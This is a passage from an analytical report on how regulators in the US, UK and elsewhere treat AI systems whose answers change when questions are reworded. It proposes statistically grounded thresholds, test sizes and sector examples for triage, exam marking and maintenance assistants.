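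The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026, along with its policy on low-risk wellness products. The agency kept its policy of not regulating such products, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026). The FDA's commissioner presented both documents as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, but Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) points out that neither specifically mentions AI. On 7 January the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

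For software that does count as a device, the most relevant FDA text is the draft guidance from which Shyr and colleagues took their definitions of repeatability and reproducibility. A manufacturer could test reproducibility using different wordings as the changed conditions, which would come close to measuring consistency under rephrasing. But FDA guidance does not bind companies, even when final, and the definition sets no minimum level of agreement.

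### Britain's medicines regulator

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) makes a similar distinction for general chatbots. In 2023 it explained that a language model is unlikely to count as a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but probably will if someone adapts or promotes it for a medical purpose. Britain's device regulations date from 2002 and are based on an older European directive, which also requires repeatability and reliability but sets no numerical threshold for either.

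In 2024 the MHRA opened the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with companies to test AI medical devices and find where existing rules fall short. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in health care. A rephrasing test would fit either, but neither the programme nor the commission's creation required manufacturers to run one.

### A number in Utah

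Utah set a numerical requirement for a pilot it announced in January 2026, in which software from a company called Doctronic could renew prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. Under the announced terms, doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software could renew that class without a doctor's prior approval. The pilot covered about 190 common drugs and excluded some riskier groups, such as strong painkillers.

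The requirement of 250 reviews sets no limit on errors. Even if doctors found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, the software would make about 1,200 mistakes in renewing 100,000 prescriptions in that class.

The reviews would also miss most effects of wording. Each patient describes their condition once, so the doctor can judge whether the decision was right but not whether saying "dizzy spells" instead of "light-headedness" would have changed it. Testing that would require submitting the same case again in different words. The reviews have an advantage over the benchmarks in earlier sections, because they use real patients' wording and a doctor judges the result.

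### Exams and classrooms

Ofqual bans the use of AI as the sole marker, as Williamson described in 2026, but the ban doesn't specify how consistent an AI marker must be. Exam boards may use AI in other ways, such as checking human marking. The marking tolerances described earlier apply to human examiners.

The wording of an essay can still affect its final mark if the human marker sees the model's mark first. An examiner who would have given the essay 14 may accept the model's 12 as reasonable, even if the model gave 12 only because the pupil wrote informally. The rule therefore protects pupils more when the examiner marks independently.

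In January 2025, England's Department for Education published safety expectations for generative AI software that pupils use in class. It reissued them as product safety standards a year later. Developers should test a product with a realistic range of users and uses, and the product should consistently perform as intended. The expectations also stated that filters for harmful content should work across different languages, common misspellings and abbreviations.

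That is an unusually direct requirement about wording. A filter that blocks a request for instructions on self-harm should also block the same request with a spelling mistake. The department applied this idea to harmful content, but not to whether a tutor explains fractions correctly to a pupil who writes "how u add 1/2 an 1/3". The standards give no pass rate and depend largely on developers testing their products and schools asking for the results.

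Texas allows more automation in exams. In the 2023–24 school year, its education agency began using an automated system to score written answers in state tests, and planned for people to score about a quarter of them as well. Answers went to a person if, for example, the system had low confidence in its score. The system was built for scoring and is not a general chatbot. Checking for low confidence may miss answers whose scores depend on their wording. Tests by Alkaeed and colleagues suggest that confidence has this weakness in small medical models, which were often confident and wrong.

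### Guidance on testing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance that companies and regulators in many countries use. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) treats a system as robust if it maintains its performance in a variety of circumstances. It also recommends that tests include measures of uncertainty, and that developers document how far results apply beyond the test conditions. A 2024 supplement on generative AI warns against drawing broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests.

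A company applying this advice to a triage chatbot would have good reason to test several wordings and report a margin of error. But "a variety of circumstances" could equally mean different hospitals, languages or types of patient. A company could test all of those with one wording per question and reasonably claim to have followed the framework.

A 2020 technical report on testing AI-based systems, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, describes a suitable method more exactly. It recommends metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. When the change should have no effect, this is the invariance test that Ribeiro and colleagues used in CheckList. The report explains how to find failures but not how many are acceptable, which would depend on the use.

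### The nearest equivalents to a limit

| Rule or guidance | What it requires on consistency | Number | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 (from December 2027) | Consistent performance; resilience to inconsistencies | None | The company, or an outside body for many medical devices |
| EU medical device law | Repeatability and reliability | None | An outside body, except for low-risk devices |
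| FDA draft guidance | Defines repeatability and reproducibility | None | The FDA |
| US decision-support exemption | Nothing specific | None | The doctor who uses the software |
| Utah pilot | Nothing specific | First 250 renewals per drug class | Doctors |
| Ofqual | No AI as sole marker | None for AI | Exam boards and Ofqual |
| English classroom standards | Consistent performance; filters that handle misspellings | None | Developers and schools |
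| Texas state tests | Nothing specific | About a quarter of answers | Human scorers |
| NIST framework | Stable performance in varied circumstances | None | Nobody, as it is voluntary |

The English standard on filters comes closest to a limit on changed answers, because under it the outcome should stay the same when the wording changes. Article 15 has the widest scope and will be legally binding once it applies. Only Utah and Texas set numerical requirements for an AI system's work, and both specify how much of it people must check.

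## How a regulator could set a threshold

A regulator that wants to limit how often rephrasing changes a system's answers has to decide how much harm is acceptable, which is a political judgement. It then has to find out whether the system stays within that limit, which is a technical question. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that current assessments of AI mix the two. They propose that an authority first publish an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. Testers would then calculate an upper bound on the system's true failure rate and compare it with the published figure.

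The authority could choose the figure by working back from how much harm it will tolerate, by matching the consistency of the professionals who do the task now, or by requiring a system to be no worse than the present service. It could also set no figure and rely on disclosure, monitoring and gradual release.

### Working back from tolerable harm

Suppose a chatbot tells patients how soon they need care, and 10,000 people with an urgent problem use it each year. A second check, by a nurse or by other software, catches 80% of unsafe flips. The health service will tolerate at most 10 urgent cases a year that get past both. If u is the share of urgent cases in which the patient's wording causes an unsafe flip, then

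missed cases = 10,000 × u × (1 − 0.8)

Ten missed cases give u = 10 / 2,000, or 0.5%. At that rate the chatbot would wrongly tell 50 urgent patients to wait, and the check would catch 40 of them. Process engineers do a similar calculation. According to Omron's *How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined*, they find the highest acceptable failure probability for the safety system by dividing the tolerable rate of accidents by the rate at which dangerous situations arise.

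The best argument for this approach is that people can see how the regulator set the limit and dispute it. Anyone who thinks 10 missed cases are too many can argue for five, which would lower the limit to 0.25%. The regulator should probably express the harm as a rate, here one missed case per 1,000 urgent patients. Otherwise a service with ten times as many patients would face a limit ten times as strict.

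The main weakness is that the answer depends on assumptions that few people have measured, above all the share of errors that the second check catches. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) offers some evidence. Its researchers inserted faults into records of what clinical agents had done, then counted how many faults each check detected. The last column applies those rates to the triage example:

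| Second check | Faults caught | Allowed unsafe flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 71% | 0.34% |
| Majority of model judges | 87% | 0.77% |
| Both together | 97% | 3.3% |

The allowed rate varies almost tenfold with the choice of check. The 97% figure may be too optimistic for a real service, because accidental errors can be subtler than inserted ones. An average can also hide a kind of error that a check never catches. The benchmark's original grader detected 91% of the faults overall but accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory test. If a check missed every unsafe flip, the limit would have to be 0.1%.

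The calculation also leaves out consistent errors. If the chatbot tells 0.2% of urgent patients to wait no matter how they word their message, and the check catches 80% of these errors too, they account for 4 of the 10 missed cases. The limit for unsafe flips then falls to 0.3%.

Published flip rates are much higher than the 0.5% limit. SAIL Lab's August rates for hard X-ray questions were about 11 to 22 times the limit, though they count flips in both directions. The 2025 triage study of older models is a closer comparison. In that study, colourful language alone led the models to wrongly advise managing at home at a rate about 12 times the limit.

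### How many cases a test needs

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to tests for harmful output. At the same confidence level, a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts could still have a true rate of harmful answers of up to 0.57%.

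To show that the rate of unsafe flips is below 0.5%, a tester needs about 600 distinct urgent cases with no unsafe flips. A limit of one in 100,000 would take 300,000 cases.

A test that allows no failures will also reject many good systems. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.25%, half the limit, would get through 600 cases without an unsafe flip only 22% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) plans for this situation, in which the true rate is about half the limit, by fixing in advance both the risk of passing a bad system and the risk of failing a good one. A larger test can allow some failures and still give 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%:

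| Urgent cases tested | Unsafe flips allowed | Chance that a chatbot with a rate of 0.25% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 22% |
| 1,550 | 3 | 46% |
| 3,900 | 12 | 82% |

The trials must use different cases, since extra wordings of the same case add much less information. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found similar problems in AI companies' published safety results. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task, and an Anthropic result counted tasks that the model had attempted up to 30 times each. Neither count can be used as the number of independent trials. The paper points out that a reported 0% failure rate means little without the number of trials. No failures in 50 trials would leave an upper limit of about 6% on that rate, while none in 5,000 would lower the limit to 0.06%.

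The test messages also have to resemble the ones real users send. Suppose a chatbot has an unsafe flip rate of 0.2% for formal messages and 2% for informal ones. If 90% of the test messages are formal, the measured rate is 0.38% and the chatbot seems to pass. If half of real patients' messages are informal, the true rate is 1.1%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* corrects for this by weighting each class of test case by how often it should occur in use. For a chatbot, estimating those frequencies requires a sample of real messages.

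### Failure targets in aviation and process safety

Levy and Perl take aviation as their model because it already has numerical limits. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, ties the acceptable probability of a failure to its worst effect:

| Effect of the failure | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
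| Major, possibly with injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous, with serious injury or death for a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic, with multiple deaths | about 1 in a billion |

The last figure is also based on how much harm is tolerable. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a target of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours. It assumes that about 100 different failures could cause a fatal accident in a large aircraft, so each may occur at most once in a billion flight hours.

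In process safety, IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that automatically shut down a chemical reactor. It has four safety integrity levels, each ten times as strict as the one below. According to The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a system at level 1 may fail between one in 100 and one in 10 of the times it has to act. At level 4, the strictest, the range is one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. The triage limit of 0.5%, or one in 200, would fall within level 2.

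Writers sometimes misquote the requirement for level 4, the strictest level. A table by Rabanser and colleagues gives it as a failure probability below one in 100,000. In the introduction to the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), one in 100,000 is the lowest failure probability that anyone may claim for a single system that acts on demand. The table presents this limit on claims as a requirement. The committee considered the limit the best that relatively complex systems could achieve at the time.

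These targets transfer poorly to language models, partly because engineers usually show that a system meets them by calculation, not by direct testing. By the rule of three, showing a rate of one failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers instead combine the known failure rates of parts such as sensors, processors and valves. A language model has no separate parts with known failure rates, so this method does not carry over. Even for conventional systems, the estimate depends on the assumptions. In The 61508 Association's worked example, allowing for imperfect maintenance tests and for faults that disable several parts at once changed the estimate from one failure in 777 demands to one in 295.

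A flip also differs from the failure of a worn valve. Valves fail at random times, while a model that mishandles a certain wording will tend to do so whenever someone uses it. Engineers call such built-in faults systematic. IEC accepts that nobody can in general calculate their probability, and its standard controls them through rules on design and checking. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, course material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, concludes that the standard's current edition does not permit AI in safety functions, partly because an AI system's specification exists only implicitly, in its training data. A 2024 report from ISO and IEC suggests ways to use AI in safety functions, and the two bodies are developing it into a formal standard.

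The most serious difficulty is that nobody can list all the inputs. A pressure sensor has a known range, but patients can describe chest pain in countless ways. Levy and Perl's method makes small random changes to an input, within a fixed distance of the original, and estimates how often they would cause an error. They demonstrate it on a car's automatic braking system. Wording has no such natural measure of distance, and in PSF-Med the similarity of two questions barely predicted whether the answer would flip. The method also assumes that the model's scores for its most likely wrong answer follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation. Levy and Perl acknowledge that this assumption does not always hold, for example with typing errors in text given to language models.

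The FAA had a similar problem with equipment such as emergency slides. It could not define scenarios for them because too many different events can lead to an evacuation, so it exempts such equipment from the probability rule and requires specific design features or demonstrations of reliability instead. A health regulator could likewise require a triage chatbot to ask every patient with a headache how suddenly it began, regardless of the chatbot's flip rate.

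Two other aviation principles would transfer well. The acceptable probability of a failure falls as the resulting harm gets worse, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. For a language model, the second principle would mean that a single answer to one wording of a question should never be enough to open a valve or send an ambulance away.

### Matching the professionals

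A regulator could instead base the threshold on how consistent people are. If nurses who read differently worded versions of the same message disagree about its urgency 4% of the time, the regulator could let a chatbot change its answer up to 4% of the time when a message is reworded. The chatbot would not have to be perfectly consistent, which nobody expects of nurses either. This approach also suits tasks with no single right answer, and exam boards already judge examiners by similar tolerances.

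*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) uses this reasoning to limit errors when several models check medical text in sequence. For uses with low clinical risk, it caps the combined error rate at 0.30, on the grounds that automated checks should add no more uncertainty than legitimate disagreement within expert panels does. By its own estimate, each check that is 85% accurate adds about 0.15 to the combined rate, so three such checks would exceed the limit. The paper describes its thresholds as preliminary.

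The main weakness is that disagreement between professionals includes mistakes as well as reasonable differences of opinion. A limit copied from it could permit avoidable errors, and a model would repeat the same errors for every user. The figure for professionals is also often missing. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about the rules that Australian doctors must follow. On rules for prescribing subsidised medicines, the models' answers were right 56% of the time. No doctors took the test, so it is unclear whether that is better or worse than ordinary practice.

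### No worse than the present service

Many people who ask a chatbot about chest pain at night would otherwise search the web or do nothing. A regulator could compare the chatbot with those alternatives, which would count the harm of having no chatbot that the other approaches leave out. Medical researchers use a non-inferiority test for such comparisons. They decide in advance how much worse a new treatment may be, then check that it is very unlikely to be worse than that. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists this test as one way to argue that an AI system is safe enough, but warns that such statistical arguments are sensitive to the choice of measure, biased data and the assumption that cases are independent.

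Suppose a telephone service misses 2% of urgent cases and the regulator allows a chatbot to miss at most one percentage point more. If the two are equally good, a trial would need about 2,400 urgent cases per group for an 80% chance of showing that the chatbot is within that margin. With a margin of half a point, it would need about 9,700 per group.

This approach can preserve a bad service or make it worse. If each new tool is allowed to miss one percentage point more cases than the last, five tools in succession could pass while the share of missed cases rose by five points. The regulator can prevent this decline by always comparing new tools with the original service. Beating the present service is also hard, and the chatbots in the British trial described earlier did not do so.

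### Disclosure, monitoring and staged release

A regulator could also set no numerical limit, as in most current rules, and instead require companies to publish flip rates, release products to a few sites first, and report failures. One argument for waiting is that no study has yet measured how often a changed answer harms a patient, so any limit chosen now would be partly arbitrary. A staged release would also collect wordings from real use, which most tests lack. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to full use, and that they investigate and report incidents.

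The process industry combines monitoring with a numerical target. Lundteigen describes how plant operators record every failure of a safety system and recalculate its failure rate at regular intervals. If the rate exceeds the limit, they test the equipment more often or consider replacing it.

Flips are harder to monitor than stuck valves because the record normally contains only one wording of each case, as in Utah's pilot. To find them, software would have to resubmit a sample of real messages in new words and compare the answers. If 0.5% of urgent messages produced unsafe flips, the software would find about 10 in a sample of 2,000.

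Disclosure helps only people who can act on it. Epstein, a general practitioner, reports that Australian practices rarely learn which model their software uses, and a patient in an emergency will not compare flip rates. We think disclosure alone suits low-risk uses, and suits other uses only while a regulator collects the evidence to set a threshold.

### The parts of a usable rule

The rule described here combines the proposals above with the test methods described earlier. No regulator has adopted it, and none of the proposals contains all of it.

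The rule would apply to one product, one intended use and one group of users, with separate limits for accuracy, all-wordings accuracy and unsafe flips. A chatbot that always answers "go to hospital" has no unsafe flips, but it would fail on accuracy. A limit on accuracy alone would treat all wrong answers as equal. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) labels 289 of the 865 answer options to its 200 test questions as "high-risk error" and 85 as "unsafe answer". Two models with the same accuracy could therefore differ a good deal in how dangerous their wrong answers are. The rule also has to fix the number of wordings, for example at five, because all-wordings accuracy falls as testers add more.

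A model can avoid errors by declining to answer, so the rule needs a minimum share of questions answered. Epstein proposes limits on both accuracy and confident errors, which are wrong answers the model gave without saying it was unsure. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 20.4% of the questions and had fewer confident errors than ten models with higher accuracy. Declining is useful if a person handles the declined questions.

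A regulator needs a separate result for each important group of users. Suppose the unsafe flip rate is 4% for the 10% of patients who write in limited English and 0.1% for everyone else. The overall rate is 0.49%, so the chatbot passes a limit of 0.5%, even though the rate for patients with limited English is eight times that limit. Showing that the chatbot meets the limit for each of five groups would take at least 3,000 urgent cases, 600 per group.

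The test should also change the evidence while keeping the question the same, as the blank-image test did for X-rays, and check that the answer changes when it should. This catches systems that give consistent answers because they ignore what the user supplied.

Developers should not see the test wordings, because they could train a model on them. Epstein published 30 questions and held back 112. But testing required sending all 142 to the models' providers, and three models ran through a service that offered no control over data collection, so Epstein cannot guarantee that the hidden questions will stay out of later training data. An independent body would therefore have to keep the questions and replace them regularly.

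The regulator should fix the limit, the number of cases and the answer key before it sees any results. *AusClinBench* is unusually open about what can go wrong otherwise. Epstein raised the pass mark from 90% to 95% after seeing early results. The best model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, scored 92.7%, with a 95% interval from 87.1% to 96.0%, so the test could not show whether it was above or below either mark. Showing that a model with that score falls short of 95% would take about 350 questions. If the key had been wrong on two of the answers marked correct, correcting it would also have been enough to fail the model.

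Finally, the company should repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions or the software around it changes. Process engineers follow a similar rule. According to Lundteigen, even a new setpoint (the value at which a safety system acts) may require them to revise the original hazard analysis. A smaller test could cover minor changes, as long as the regulator defines in advance what counts as minor.

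### One example for each sector

The numbers in these examples are illustrative, except for the triage limits, which follow from the earlier calculation. Those limits add up to 0.5%, so consistent errors and unsafe flips together account for no more than 10 missed cases.

| | Triage chatbot for patients | Second marker for history essays | Assistant for maintenance technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
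| Accuracy | Tells at most 0.2% of urgent patients to wait when a clinician words the case | Within the exam board's tolerance as often as trained examiners | At least 99% of answers agree with the manual |
| All-wordings accuracy, five wordings | Right level of care in 90% of all cases | Within tolerance for 95% of essays | 97% of questions |
| Unsafe flips | At most 0.3% of urgent cases | At most 1% of essays lose a grade when only the style changes | No change from "No" to "Yes" in 3,000 distinct questions |
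| User groups | Limited English, older patients, men and women | Non-native writers and pupils who write informally | New staff and contractors |
| Evidence check | Advice becomes more urgent when the headache is sudden | Mark falls when the argument gets weaker | Answer changes when the limit in the manual changes |
| If it fails | A nurse reads every message | Examiners mark without it | It shows the relevant page and gives no answer |

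The limits in the triage example are based on tolerable harm, because a service can count missed emergencies. The marking rule applies the same standard as for examiners, because two good examiners can fairly disagree about an essay. In the maintenance test, 3,000 questions without an unsafe flip would leave an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of unsafe flips. That is too high for a system that opens valves itself, so the technician has to check the manual before acting.

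### Arguments over fixed numbers

Levy and Perl make the most direct case for fixed numbers. They argue that nobody can verify compliance with a law that requires acceptable risk without defining it. Epstein wants a minimum standard for the models inside clinical products, similar to Australia's list of permitted ingredients for certain medicines. Rabanser and colleagues also want thresholds, but as one part of an organisation's decision to use an agent. They warn that a high score could create a false sense of security or help to justify releasing a system too early. The FAA, which has used numerical thresholds for decades, similarly says that a design that meets them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

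A common objection, shared by Rabanser and colleagues, is that companies will optimise for the test. Keeping the test wordings hidden only partly prevents this, because a company could still train its model to handle the usual kinds of rephrasing and leave other weaknesses untouched. Using new wordings from real users would make this harder, as would setting several limits that a company cannot all meet with one trick. Companies can also game a rule without numbers, by choosing the measure on which their product looks best.

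Numbers can also become outdated. In July 2026 the best model in *AusClinBench* was clearly below the 90% mark, but by September a newer model had scored high enough that the test could not show whether it was below 90%. The answer key was also out of date. It gave 10 years as the minimum preventive treatment after one kind of rheumatic fever, although the Australian guideline had changed this to 5 years in 2020, so 19 of the 28 models lost the mark for giving the current figure. A limit based on the best existing model would need constant revision. A limit based on tolerable harm would last longer, because the number of missed emergencies that a society will accept does not depend on which models are available. The questions and the key would still need regular updates.

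Testing costs may favour large firms. If three clinicians each spend 10 minutes on each of 1,500 urgent cases, the answer key alone takes 750 hours, a small expense for a large AI company but a serious one for a start-up. A public body could build the test once and charge companies by size. Epstein's proposal would spread the cost further, because many products could use a model that had passed. But approval of the model cannot replace a test of the finished product, because a model's score rose by up to 36 percentage points when Epstein supplied the relevant rule with the question. Reworded questions make testing the product more important, since its own instructions may change which wordings cause problems.

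We think the most persuasive objection is that a strict limit could block a tool that is better than what people have now. Suppose a telephone service wrongly tells 3% of urgent patients to wait, a new chatbot would wrongly tell 1%, and a second check catches 80% of the errors from either. Among 10,000 urgent patients a year, the telephone service would miss 60 and the chatbot 20. A 0.5% limit on errors before the second check would keep the chatbot out, and the telephone service would miss 40 more urgent patients a year than the chatbot would have.

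A regulator could allow for this with a temporary licence. The company would first have to show in a trial that its tool performs better than the present service, including for the groups it serves worst. It would then release the tool in stages, with a fixed date for meeting the full limit. The exception should depend on evidence about the service patients would otherwise use. Many chatbot users could have called a nurse, so a company should not qualify by claiming only that its chatbot is better than nothing.
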